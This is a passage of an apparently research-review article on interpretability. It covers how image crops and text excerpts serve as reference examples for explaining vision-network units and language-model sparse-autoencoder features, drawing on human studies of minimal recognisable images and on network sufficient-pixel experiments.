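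The fall in accuracy for neurons gives a rough idea of how much the control achieved. Suppose that on a share c of the trials, people recognise only the category and not the feature. They get all of these trials right with unmatched photographs but have to guess with perfectly matched ones and get half right, so accuracy falls by c/2. A fall of 2.6 points would then mean that people relied on category alone in about 5% of trials. Either people rarely used the shortcut or the control left most of it in place.

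This reasoning doesn't explain why accuracy with directions rose. The rise may have been noise. People may also learn more from matched contrasts when a unit has one clear feature, since seeing a fish with scales next to one without visible scales draws attention to the scales. They would learn less from such contrasts about a neuron that responds to a mixture of things, which would also widen the gap. Nobody has tested this explanation.

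### Why the control worked only in part

Colin and colleagues write that looking through the trials by hand suggested "only partial success", and they leave a better control to future work.

One possible reason is that ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs in each of its 1,000 categories. If a unit ignored category, the 400 photographs at the bottom of its ranking would include an average of 0.4 from any one category. A unit that responds to something typical of beagles will have even fewer beagles there, so the match has to be broader. A person who sees nine beagles opposite nine assorted dogs can still pick the beagle, so the control is probably weakest for the units where the shortcut is most useful.

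With directions, accuracy rose with layer depth in both networks (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38), while with neurons there was no reliable trend. The shortcut might also explain part of this rise. Later layers tend to contain the units for whole objects, so the photographs that activate those units most strongly are the most likely to share a category.

Shared object category is a less convincing explanation for the overall advantage of directions. If people did better with directions only because the photographs shared a category more often, matching the categories should have narrowed the gap, but it widened. An automated study by Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, also supports this view. They had a program do the forced-choice task by choosing the query most similar to the strong references, measuring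 similarity by colour, general appearance or category label. Directions beat neurons on all three measures, by the most with colour and the least with category. However, they tested only an early layer of a network trained on small pictures, where category should matter least.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey et al., 2025) reports a similar result for AlexNet, an older CNN. Principal components, the directions along which AlexNet's activations vary most, were significantly more interpretable than neurons.

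The choice between neurons and directions can also change which network looks easier to understand. In Colin and colleagues' experiments with the control, ResNet50 scored higher than VGG16 when they tested directions, but the two networks did not differ significantly when they tested neurons. They suggest that ResNet50 spreads its patterns over more neurons, so testing neurons one at a time underestimates how easy the network is to understand.

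### Scores without informative references

A follow-up, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), measured elimination directly. It reused trials from the nine-network study but replaced the strong references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, around place 25,000 of 50,000, which show almost nothing about the feature. The contrasting photographs stayed the same, so anyone who scored above 50% had probably worked out what to reject.

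| Network | Strong references (Zimmermann and colleagues) | Middle-ranked references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26 points |

Accuracy with the middle-ranked references was significantly above chance for both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. If the people who saw these references either knew the answer or guessed, they found it by elimination alone in 20% of the ResNet-50 trials and 7% of the ViT-B/32 trials. With strong references, accuracy was higher for ResNet-50, but it improved more for ViT-B/32.

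The middle-ranked references are a better baseline than 50%, but they account for only part of the shortcut. People who didn't see the strong references couldn't notice that those all showed fish and then choose the fish. The 23 points that strong references added for ResNet-50 could therefore still reflect many trials in which people recognised only a category. Meaningless references may also mislead people who are told to match them, which would make the baseline too low.

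### Pointing at the feature

Because of these problems, Colin and colleagues dropped the forced choice in the rest of the follow-up. Participants saw nine strongly activating photographs, a heatmap for each, and a synthetic image. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. Recognizing a fish in the photograph isn't enough to know whether to click on its eye, fin or scales.

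A click on the new photograph scores 50 where the unit's heatmap for that photograph has its average value, and 100 at the heatmap's peak. For sparse autoencoder features, the median score ranged from 71 to 86 across six vision transformers.

Category may still help here in a weaker form. Someone who always clicks on the main object will often beat the average value of the heatmap, because the average includes the background. In the occlusion study by Zimmermann and colleagues, a rule about the main object did about as well as people who had seen references. Testing a group without references would show how much of the score above 50 comes from clicking on the main object.

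People were better at locating features in models with more concentrated activations (a correlation of 0.91). This is weak support for crops, based on the idea that a feature confined to a small region should fit in one. The correlation rests on only six models, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship of this kind when they compared units within a model. A concentrated heatmap also gives people a more precise hint about where to look, so the benefit may have come from the heatmap's marking.

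### Would a crop remove the shortcut?

The three experiments on neurons and directions used only whole photographs. They show that object category can help people score well, but not whether using crops would reduce the problem.

Cropping a picture of a fish would remove some clues to what it is, such as the river, the angler and the outline of the body. But a patch of scales still suggests a fish. Cropping is least effective against the shortcut when a feature belongs to one kind of object, which is also when people can most easily use the shortcut. It works best for features that many kinds of object share, such as stripes or a curved edge.

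Colin and colleagues measured this in one example, although a program did the judging. In a second task, participants described each feature in words, and CLIP scored how well the description fitted the photographs. The researchers normally gave CLIP 96-pixel crops around the peak of each heatmap, about 18% of the picture, and compared the results with those for whole photographs. They tested two descriptions of their own on one feature.

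| Description | Score with whole photographs | Score with crops |
|---|---|---|
| "stingray" | 0.312 | 0.261 |
| "stingray's bulging eyes" | 0.312 | 0.290 |

Naming the animal scored as well as naming the part with whole photographs, but lower with crops. Even with crops, the animal name, "stingray", scored well above 0.19, the average for descriptions paired with pictures of other features. Cropping reduced its lead over that baseline by about two fifths, so the category became less obvious but could still be detected.

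For the participants' own descriptions, using crops instead of whole photographs hardly mattered. Each model's median score changed by at most 0.006. However, all of these participants had seen whole photographs with heatmaps, so the result doesn't show what they would have written after seeing only crops.

Cropping the references also leaves the queries unchanged. A person who sees nine patches of scales may think "fish" and choose the whole fish over the whole dog without knowing whether the unit needs scales. The test can detect this only with some pairs of queries. The table assumes a unit that responds to scales on any animal, so the unit should respond to a carp, which has scales, but not to a catfish, which doesn't.

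| Query that activates the unit more | Other query | Person who thinks "fish" | Person who thinks "scales" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carp | Terrier | Right | Right |
| Carp | Catfish | Has to guess | Right |
| Snake | Catfish | Wrong | Right |

Pairs like the first could make whole photographs look better than crops because a whole fish is easier to recognise than a patch of its skin. Whole references would help people choose the carp over the terrier even if crops taught them more about the scales. Any experiment that varies extent also needs pairs like the second and third.

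The researcher would first have to run the photographs through the network to confirm the table's entries for the unit. If catfish activate the unit as strongly as carp do and snakes don't activate it, the unit responds to fish in general. A person who answered "fish" would be right, and a crop showing only scales would have made the feature look narrower than it is.

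## The smallest sufficient image for a person and for a network

The size of the smallest recognisable crop depends partly on whether a person or a network has to recognise it. Vision researchers have looked for the limit for both, but for object classes such as "fish" rather than for units inside a network.

A sufficient image for people is a patch that most viewers can name but can't name if it is made slightly smaller or blurrier. For a network, it is a set of pixels that keeps the probability of a class above a threshold when a researcher masks the rest. People always see one connected patch, while the network's pixels can lie anywhere in the picture. Both definitions are local, so a picture can contain many sufficient images, and a smaller one may exist elsewhere.

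### Cutting a picture down until people fail

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) started with ten greyscale images, each of a different class of object, such as an eagle or a plane. They asked people online to name the object. If at least half succeeded, the researchers made five reduced versions of the image. Four were crops, one from each corner, that kept 80% of the width and height. The fifth kept the whole image at 80% of its resolution. New participants then tried to name the object in each version, and the researchers repeated the process with every version that at least half could recognise. A minimal recognisable image was one that at least half could recognise, but whose five reduced versions all fell below that threshold.

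The researchers measured size in image samples, the number of values needed to represent a patch without redundancy. Going from 50 by 50 samples to 40 by 40 leaves 1,600 of 2,500, or 64%. A second reduction by the same proportion leaves 41% of the original, and a third leaves about 26%. Cropping toward a corner removes the first 36% as a strip along two sides, while lowering the resolution removes fine detail throughout the patch but still shows the same area. A minimal image can therefore show a small part clearly or a larger part coarsely. The researchers enlarged every patch to 100 by 100 pixels so that nobody failed just because it was too small on the screen.

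On their project page, Ullman and colleagues report that about 14,000 people viewed 3,553 patches. Each person took part only once and saw one patch from each picture, because anyone who had seen more of the eagle could have recognised a scrap of its wing. Each patch therefore received about 40 answers on average.

Recognition fell sharply when minimal images were reduced further. The largest drop between a minimal image and one of its five reduced versions averaged 0.57. If 80% of people could name the minimal image, for example, only about 23% could name the worst of its reduced versions. *Minimal Images Class*, a set of lecture slides by Ullman, gives more extreme pairs, including one where recognition fell from 93% to 3%. Taking the largest of five differences exaggerates the average a little, because chance makes some versions look worse than they are, but with 40 answers per image this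 probably adds less than 0.1.

The same cut would have had little effect on a complete picture, because a whole eagle has many other clues. In a minimal image, nearly every remaining clue matters, so the smallest crop that people can recognise is a risky reference example. If 40 samples across is only just enough, 50 is safer.

### Masking pixels until a network fails

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues looked for what they call sufficient input subsets. A set of pixels S is sufficient for a class if

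f(S) ≥ τ

where f(S) is the probability the network gives the class when only the pixels in S keep their values, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. Every other pixel takes the average value over all pictures, which should tell the network as little as possible.

Checking every possible set would take far too long, so the researchers used a method called backward selection:

1. Mask each remaining pixel on its own and record the probability of the class the network originally predicted.
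2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss lowers that probability least.
3. Repeat until the whole picture is masked, keeping a list of the order.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the probability reaches τ.

The pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so the first round takes 1,024 runs of the network. The second takes 1,023, and so on, for a total of about 525,000. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the total would be over 1.2 billion.

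For larger pictures, Carter and colleagues developed a gradient version. It uses a single backward pass through the network to estimate how much masking each pixel would change the probability, then masks a batch of the least important pixels. With batches of 100, the larger picture needs about 500 steps. The estimates are less exact than trying every pixel, so the final set may be bigger than necessary, but the researchers check that it reaches the threshold.

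### Fifty-one pixels

On CIFAR-10, the average sufficient subset at a threshold of 99% contained less than 5% of a picture's pixels. The researchers also kept only 5% of the pixels in each test picture, about 51, and measured how often networks trained on complete pictures still gave the right class.

| Network | Complete pictures | 5% chosen by backward selection | 5% chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
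| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

With ten classes, random guessing would be 10% accurate. The networks were almost as accurate on the chosen pixels as on the complete pictures, and on average they were slightly more confident.

Four people then tried to classify the same kind of image. They saw 100 test pictures, first with 5% of the pixels, then with 30% and 50%, and chose from the ten classes each time. With 5%, they were right 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for people shown complete CIFAR-10 pictures. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it for about one picture in ten. The researchers suspect that colour helped, since blue pixels suggest a plane, a ship or a bird. Accuracy rose steadily with the share of pixels shown.

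Four people are a small sample, but the gap between 19% and more than 92% is too large for the sample size to matter much. The scattering of the pixels matters more, because 51 separate dots show no outline and hardly any texture. The test therefore doesn't measure how well people would do with a connected crop of the same area, about 7 by 7 pixels.

ImageNet pictures gave a similar result. Inception v3, a successor to Inception V1, needed an average of 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. Across 1,000 pictures, these pixels lay mostly along the borders, although the object is usually near the centre. For a pizza, they followed the edge of the plate and the table behind it. For a giant panda, they included some of the bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

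Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class where people see nothing meaningful.

### Sufficient pixels may not be the ones the network used

Backward selection tries a huge number of masks and keeps those that favour the predicted class. It may find a combination of pixels that works by accident, for example because of the artificial edges between real and masked pixels.

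The researchers answer that the chosen pixels carry real information. They trained new networks on only the 5% subsets, and these scored 92% to 95% on the matching test subsets. Networks trained on random 5% subsets scored only 50% to 54%. On ImageNet, a network trained on 10% subsets scored 71.4%, compared with about 77% for the original network on complete images.

This answer is only partly convincing. The selection depends on the class the first network predicted, so the positions of the remaining pixels could reveal the class. If the method tended to keep pixels in the top corners for planes and near the bottom for ships, a new network could learn the positions and ignore the colours. Comparing with random subsets doesn't rule this out, because their positions don't depend on the class.

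The chosen pixels also worked poorly for other networks trained on complete pictures. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same pictures from a different random start, reached 25.8% on those subsets. Two other architectures scored 29.2% and 27.5%. A subset that is sufficient for one network is therefore usually not sufficient for another, even though its pixels are unaltered from the original picture.

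Even for that network, the subset isn't necessarily what produced the original prediction. The plate is enough for the network to predict "pizza", but the toppings might also be enough, and the network probably uses both when it is given the whole picture. The two versions of the algorithm also found different subsets of the same CIFAR-10 pictures. The gradient version tended to select pixels near the border there too, so the border pixels on ImageNet may partly result from the method.

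### Whose limit a crop sits at

Ullman and colleagues also ran their patches through computer vision models, including a deep network, and found no comparable drop in recognition at the human limit. They concluded that people use features and processes that the models of the time lacked.

Later work showed that the comparison was uneven. In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) tested every square region of a given size in 500 ImageNet pictures on three networks. They moved each region by one pixel or trimmed two pixels from its side and recorded whether a right answer became wrong or the reverse. With ResNet, at least one way of trimming changed the result for nearly 8% of regions a fifth as wide as the picture and nearly 2% of regions four fifths as wide. Regions that were already the right size for the network gave the same results, so enlarging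 the regions to fit wasn't the cause.

The researchers showed people 40 such pairs, with a separate group of 20 for each version. On average, human recognition differed by 14.5 percentage points between the two versions, while the networks' confidence differed by 56 points.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, repeated the search of Ullman and colleagues with a network instead of people. They used BagNet-33, which classifies pictures from regions of 33 by 33 pixels. At each step they cropped the picture or lowered its resolution and kept the version the network recognised best. They stopped when every further reduction brought the network's probability for the right class below 50%. At this last step, the probability fell by 0.99 on average for the original ten pictures. This test was stricter than the human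 one because it compared the minimal image with the best recognised of its reduced versions, not the worst.

| How the researchers chose the crops | Drop for people | Drop for networks |
|---|---|---|
| At the limit of human recognition (Ullman and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Where a network's answer changed (Srivastava and colleagues) | 0.145 | 0.56 |
| At the limit of BagNet-33 (Funke and colleagues) | Not tested | 0.99 |

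The first row uses the figures that Funke and colleagues quote for the comparison with machines, where the human drop is larger than the 0.57 average. The rows mix recognition rates with probabilities, and the cuts differ in size, so only the pattern is informative. People and networks both have a sharp limit, but at different places in the picture, and a crop at one limit may not be near the other.

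Srivastava and colleagues directly compared the locations of human minimal images and networks' sensitive regions for six of the ten pictures. The human minimal images centred on meaningful parts, such as the eagle's head and wing, while the networks' sensitive regions contained mostly background, and the two sets overlapped by less than 6%. However, a region only counted as sensitive if a small change altered the network's answer. If the network recognised the eagle's head reliably, the head would not count as sensitive, so the low overlap doesn't show that the network ignored it.

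### The number of possible answers

People and networks may differ partly because they had to answer different questions. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, trained networks to classify small greyscale pictures from the single most informative patch of each. A patch of 12 by 12 pixels, about 14% of the picture, was enough for at least 50% accuracy in every class. Replacing a minimal patch with even the best slightly smaller one lowered the networks' confidence by an average of 0.64. People usually couldn't recognise the minimal patches.

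Fonaryov and Lindenbaum suggest that the networks had the easier task, because they chose among ten classes while the participants of Ullman and colleagues could name anything. In their own data, when the classes included both cars and trucks, a wheel couldn't distinguish them, and the network often predicted only one of the two. They replaced several such classes to make the task easier, so a wheel is enough for "car" only because no trucks are among the options.

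This can't be the whole explanation, since the four people in the study by Carter and colleagues also had just ten options and still failed on most of the 5% subsets. But the number of options matters for reference examples. A person who looks at crops to work out what a unit responds to has no list to choose from, so a crop that lets someone pick the right answer in a test may not show enough for them to form the idea themselves.

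### After seeing the whole picture

How much of an image a person needs also depends on what they have already seen. In *Neural correlates of minimal recognizable configurations in the human brain*, Casile, Cordier and colleagues showed some of Ullman's pictures to 12 patients who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their epilepsy. The patients saw each image for one second and then named it. They saw the unrecognisable patches first, then the minimal images, then the complete pictures, and finally the unrecognisable patches again.

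The patients rarely recognised the patches at the start, but by the end they recognised the same patches almost as often as the minimal images, although nobody had told them whether their answers were right.

A researcher who has cropped a photograph of a dog down to one eye is therefore a poor judge of whether the crop is clear, and someone who hasn't seen the photograph should check it. The result also suggests a simple way to use tighter crops, which is to include one whole photograph with the region outlined. This might make eight small crops from other photographs easier to read. That is an extrapolation, because the patients saw the full picture each patch came from, and a photograph of one dog may help people less in recognizing another dog's eye.

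### Two tests for a reference example

A good reference example has to work for both the network and the person. The activation check for crops tests whether it works for the network. People who haven't seen the original picture should also be able to say what the crop shows.

Suppose a 30-pixel crop of a dog's eye preserves 85% of a unit's activation, but most people can't tell what the crop shows. Widening it to 60 pixels might add the eyelids and some fur, and people would recognise an eye. The researcher could show the wider crop and outline the part that activates the unit, so that people don't mistake the fur for the feature.

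The opposite failure is harder to notice because the crop looks convincing. If a unit responds to the bamboo in a photo of a panda, a crop of the panda's face is easy to name but leaves out the bamboo. A person choosing crops by eye would probably make this mistake because the panda is the obvious subject.

Sometimes no small crop passes both tests. If the unit depends on scattered pixels like those in the CIFAR-10 subsets, a connected crop containing them all may be nearly the whole picture, and even then people may not find the pattern. The researcher should report such a unit as unexplained. Carter and colleagues warn that explanations biased towards what people expect can make a network seem to work as intended when it doesn't. Replacing an unreadable example with a clearer one that activates the unit less would have this effect.

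### From object classes to units

These network experiments all measured the probability of a class, so the figures of 5% and 9% may not hold for a single unit. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Masking can therefore raise the probability of "plane" by removing evidence for "bird", even if the evidence for "plane" gets no stronger. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum found that small uninformative patches could receive high confidence even though their scores meant little. A unit's activation isn't converted into a share of a total, so preserving it could take more or fewer pixels.

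Converting scores to probabilities also makes changes look more abrupt. With two classes, if the correct class's score goes from 4 points ahead to 4 points behind, its probability falls from 98% to 2%. An 8-point fall in a unit's activation might be a modest share of its range. As crops get smaller, a unit's activation may therefore fall more gradually than a class's probability.

Scattered evidence is also less of a risk for units in the early and middle layers of a CNN than for units in late layers or in transformers, because the early and middle units have small receptive fields.

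The human results also need adjusting, because Ullman's participants had to name an object, and many units respond to curves, textures or colours that don't belong to a particular object. Someone shown a crop of a zebra's diagonal stripes may not be able to name the animal, but the crop may still fully explain a unit that responds to stripes. A fairer test for such units would ask people to describe the pattern or find it in another picture.

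## How much text a language model feature needs

Cropping a text is simpler than cropping an image, because most language models process text in one direction. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a feature has a separate activation at each token. That activation can depend on the token and everything before it, but not on anything after it, so the main question is how far back an excerpt has to go.

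An excerpt from the start of the text to the active token is a safe crop, like the full receptive field of a CNN neuron. But it can be thousands of words long, and as with vision transformers, nothing in the network's design justifies a shorter one.

The words after the active token can't affect the activation, but they may still help a reader. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation. The only simple description of the text that activates it is that the next word is likely to concern reputation. If the excerpt stops at the active token, the reader has to guess that word, but a few more words might make the pattern obvious.

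### The usual excerpts

Researchers usually run the model over a large body of text and store the places where each feature is most active. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, uses 36,864 passages of 128 tokens (about 4.7 million tokens) for the small language model Gemma 2 2B, according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *From Input to Output*. The site had 45 examples for one feature they examined.

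Other displays range from about 300 tokens per feature to more than 20,000. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, started with 20 excerpts per neuron, each 1,024 tokens long. Paulo and colleagues gave a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used 15 excerpts of about 21 tokens.

Passage length also affects which features researchers find. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B in passages of 256 tokens, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never activated. With passages of 1,024 tokens, 5% never activated. But on a different collection of text, closer to the sparse autoencoder's training data, only 1% never activated even with 256-token passages. So most of the features that were inactive in the first test can activate in a fairly short passage if it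 contains the right text.

### Triggers that the stored excerpts miss

Liu and colleagues use short-context probing, which places each token in the model's vocabulary in the same short template and records the feature's activation. It doesn't search existing text. The simplest template is the marker that opens every text, followed by the token. For Gemma 2 2B, this gives 255,994 two-token inputs. Other templates put a word such as "The" before the token.

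In an early run with six templates, the strongest trigger for one feature was "endforeach", a keyword that closes a loop in the programming language PHP. It ranked first in five templates and second in the other, with activations between 23.4 and 32.5. None of the available Neuronpedia examples for this feature contained it. The word may occur in the 4.7 million tokens, but anyone relying on the stored examples would have missed it.

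For another feature, most of the 45 stored examples centred on the English word "the". Probing found 22 tokens that activated the feature, none of which appeared in those examples. They included "inthe" and the Italian words "nel", "nella" and "nei", which all mean "in the". An explanation that named only the Italian words then passed all its tests.

The tests may not have been hard enough to rule out such a narrow explanation. A language model wrote sentences that should activate the feature if the explanation was right, and similar sentences that shouldn't. An explanation that covers only a small part of a feature's range can pass on both sets, unless one of the similar sentences happens to contain another trigger. A reader who knew the feature only as "Italian words for 'in the'" would be surprised by most of the stored examples. Probing also gives every token equal weight, however rare,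 so it shows what can activate a feature, not what usually does.

A single token isn't always enough to activate a feature. One feature did not activate on any of the 255,994 tokens alone. When Liu and colleagues put "Despite" in front of them, 39 tokens activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless". The shortest excerpt that could explain this feature therefore has two words.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of evidence on 100 features. A language model wrote an explanation from either Neuronpedia's excerpts or the single-token results, then tested and revised it for up to ten rounds. The score combines the share of predicted triggers that activated the feature with the share of near misses that did not.

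| Starting evidence | First explanation | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia excerpts | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Single tokens | 72.7% | 88.5% |

Single tokens did worse at first mainly because fewer of the predicted triggers worked (68%, compared with 84% for the excerpts). The difference on near misses was under 3 points. This would make sense if some features need context that a single token doesn't provide.

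The program flagged only five of the 100 features for further probing with longer templates or other words. All five came from layer 18, the second deepest of the five layers studied. The test sentences also gave the program information about context, so this result doesn't show that a single word explains each of the other 95.

### Features of a whole passage

At the other extreme, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained features that have no single active token. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, like those for image patches, encodes one token at a time. Theirs first averages the model's activations over a passage:

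m = (1 / L) × Σ h(t)

Here h(t) is the list of numbers the model computes at token t, and L is the number of tokens in the passage. The autoencoder then encodes the average m, so each feature has one activation for the whole passage. The training passages were between 32 and 512 tokens long, and the researchers tested explanations of the features on 128-token passages.

An automated judge examined 1,000 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder, reading ten strongly activating passages per feature. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the ten passages shared an idea that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. With the simplest passage-level method, 34.8% of features counted as high-level, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary autoencoder.

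A second test concerned backtracking, where a text abandons one plan and tries another. Writers often signal this with a cue word such as "wait", but "the bridge was closed, so they went home and booked a ferry" describes it without one. The researchers chose the best backtracking feature from each autoencoder and removed the cue words from the test passages. The passage-level feature still detected 66% of them, while features from two token-level autoencoders detected less than 5%. One of the token-level autoencoders had done best on the original passages, which covered several kinds of reasoning, so its features apparently depended on the cue words.

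These results are about what the features detect, not how much people need to read. Still, the word "wait" might explain much of what a token-level feature does, while a reader has to see part of both plans to recognise a change of plan. A reader needs one token for the "endforeach" feature, two for the "Despite" feature, and perhaps several sentences for backtracking, so no fixed excerpt length suits all three.

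Shortening an excerpt is also riskier when the activation is an average. Suppose each token of an 8-token phrase contributes 16 to a feature, and the other 120 tokens in the passage contribute nothing. The average is 1. Cutting the passage down to the phrase raises the average to 16, although the phrase hasn't changed. In a real model, the contributions would also change once the earlier text was gone. A small image crop filled with fur raises the average in the same way. To check whether a phrase is enough, the researcher should keep the passage at its original length and replace the other words with neutral text.

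### Pruning an excerpt to the words that matter

For features with an active token, Foote and colleagues developed a way to find the necessary context automatically. They worked with the neurons of a small six-layer language model, but the method applies equally to learned directions. It starts with the most active token in an excerpt and adds the tokens to its left, one at a time, until

a(pruned) / a(full) ≥ 0.5

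where a(full) is the activation at that token with the whole excerpt in place and a(pruned) is its activation with only the restored tokens. (Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, similarly track how a model's predictions change as the available context grows.)

In an invented example, a feature has an activation of 10 at the last word of "They paddled the canoe upstream until dusk and slept on the bank". Each word is one token, and the table omits several steps.

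| Text kept | Activation | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| bank | 0.8 | 8% |
| on the bank | 1.2 | 12% |
| until dusk and slept on the bank | 1.5 | 15% |
| upstream until dusk and slept on the bank | 5.6 | 56% |
| canoe upstream until dusk and slept on the bank | 8.7 | 87% |
| The whole sentence | 10.0 | 100% |

The rest of the procedure goes as follows:

1. The pruning stops at "upstream", because 56% is above the threshold.
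2. The program replaces each remaining word in turn with a meaningless padding token. Without "upstream", the activation at "bank" falls from 5.6 to 1.5, a loss of 73%. Without "dusk", it falls to 5.5. So "upstream" matters and "dusk" doesn't.
3. A second language model suggests words that could stand in place of "upstream". "Downstream" gives an activation of 5.4, so the program keeps it as a new example. "Yesterday" gives 1.4, less than half of 5.6, so the program discards it.

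A reader could now see "upstream … bank" and "downstream … bank", and would probably guess that the feature concerns riverbanks, not financial banks. A threshold of 80% would also have kept "canoe". Foote and colleagues chose 50% by trying it out. A stricter threshold is safer if a person will read the result, since an extra word takes little time to read.

Pruning can mislead in two ways. First, it moves the remaining words to the start of the input, which may change the activation by itself. Second, it identifies only context that raises the activation. If an earlier word such as "savings" would have stopped the feature from activating, the pruned examples won't show this, so the reader also needs contrasting examples.

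Sometimes the necessary words are far apart. Foote and colleagues found a neuron that responds to text like "category: reptiles" after an earlier "idae", the ending of scientific names such as Gekkonidae, the gecko family. The distance between the two varied, and as the researchers restored the earlier text, the activation jumped whenever they reached an "idae". An unbroken excerpt would have to include everything in between. They instead drew a diagram that links the important tokens and leaves out the rest. The diagram is much easier to read than the scattered pixels that suffice for an image classifier, because each token means something on its own.

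### How much context predicts an activation

To test the pruned examples, Foote and colleagues built a predictor for each neuron from ten excerpts and checked it on ten others. They compared it with two simpler predictors. One lists the tokens that have activated the neuron and ignores context, and the other requires an exact match of the token and the five before it.

| What the predictor uses | Layer | Correct predictions | Activations found |
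|---|---|---|---|
| Active token only | First | 45% | 89% |
| Pruned context | First | 67% | 84% |
| Token and the five before it | First | 97% | 13% |
| Active token only | Last | 20% | 81% |
| Pruned context | Last | 38% | 68% |
| Token and the five before it | Last | 86% | 26% |

The third column gives the share of predicted activations that were right, and the fourth gives the share of real activations that the predictor found. Using the active token alone finds most activations but predicts many false ones, even in the first layer, so a list of highlighted words would explain most of these neurons poorly. The six-token phrases are reliable but rarely recur. A person would do better with them, because someone who has seen "upstream" can recognise "downstream" without an exact match. The excerpts were the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly, so the figures may not hold for weaker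 activations.

Neuron activations in later layers depended on words much further back in the text than activations in early layers did. The researchers measured this by removing text gradually and averaging the effect over 100 neurons per layer.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger model without using any excerpts. They compared each feature's input direction with the model's stored representation of every token to list the tokens that should activate the feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, many early features matched a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of one word, but hardly any did after the first third of the layers. By the last layer, more than half the features instead made the model more likely to produce a coherent group of tokens.

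A short list of words may therefore explain an early feature, while a late one may need excerpts that continue past the active token. But depth is only a rough guide, because in two Gemma models the share of features that matched coherent tokens was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again at the end. The trends are more informative than the exact percentages, since the researchers set their cut-offs relative to one layer of each model.

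### What automated explainers gain from more text

Paulo and colleagues tested several ways of displaying text excerpts on more than 500 features. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, read the excerpts and wrote an explanation of the feature. A scoring model then used the explanation to predict which of 200 new excerpts activated the feature. 100 of them did, ten from each tenth of the activation range.

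More examples raised the scores slightly, and slightly longer or shorter excerpts made little difference. This is weak evidence that length is unimportant, because small changes around 32 tokens don't show what would happen at 3 or 300. The researchers expected their method to miss features that depend on longer contexts. Longer excerpts would have meant showing fewer examples or paying for a more capable explainer. For example, 1,280 tokens can hold 40 excerpts of 32 tokens or 10 of 128.

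More text may also make explanations vaguer. Liu and Deng cite a 2024 post by some of the same researchers as evidence of this. That needn't contradict the small effect on scores, since a vague explanation can still be enough to tell an active excerpt from a random one.

The choice of excerpts had a clearer effect. Explanations based only on the strongest activations were concise and specific, but they failed more often on weaker activations. Explanations based on excerpts from the whole range scored higher on average, though some were too broad. With text and an automated explainer, moderately activating examples explain moderate activations better than extreme examples do, which the forced-choice experiments with images had left open.

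The scores also measure two kinds of understanding. In one test, the scoring model judges whether a whole excerpt activates the feature. In another, it judges whether the marked tokens are the active ones. An explanation that names the right word but not the context, such as "the word 'bank'" for a feature that activates on "bank" only in the sense of a riverside, can do well on the second test but worse on the first.

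These findings may not apply to people. Paulo and colleagues report that the language models' explanations were similar to those a human wrote, but a language model can read 40 excerpts without tiring or losing track of the first, so the best display for people may differ. They also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 excerpts, and the ratings agreed fairly well with the automated scores (a correlation of 0.69 for the marked-token test and 0.59 for the whole-excerpt test). This supports using the scores to judge a finished explanation, but the raters didn't have to work out the feature from the excerpts, and the study didn't vary the excerpt length for them.

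### Similar text that leaves the feature silent

Even excerpts with a clear common theme can give a false impression of a feature. A reader who sees 15 sentences about watermelons will expect the feature to activate on the next one, but the excerpts include only the cases where it did activate. Tian and colleagues measured how often this expectation is right, which they call sensitivity:

1. They ran 2 million tokens through the model in passages of 128 and collected 15 activating examples per feature. Ten were the strongest, and they sampled the other five in a way that favoured higher activations.
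2. They cut each example to the active token and the ten tokens on either side.
3. A language model read the examples and wrote ten new texts like them. It received no description of the feature, because in early trials descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate it.
4. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activated the feature.

The second step tested excerpt length. The researchers report that many features failed to activate on their own shortened examples. They kept only features that still activated on at least 90% of their shortened examples and were common enough to supply 15 examples. Out of 10,000 features from one large autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, 2,061 remained. The published figures don't separate the two reasons for exclusion, so the share of features that need more than ten preceding tokens is unknown. Anyone who shortens excerpts for people could do the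 same check, which takes one run of the model per excerpt.

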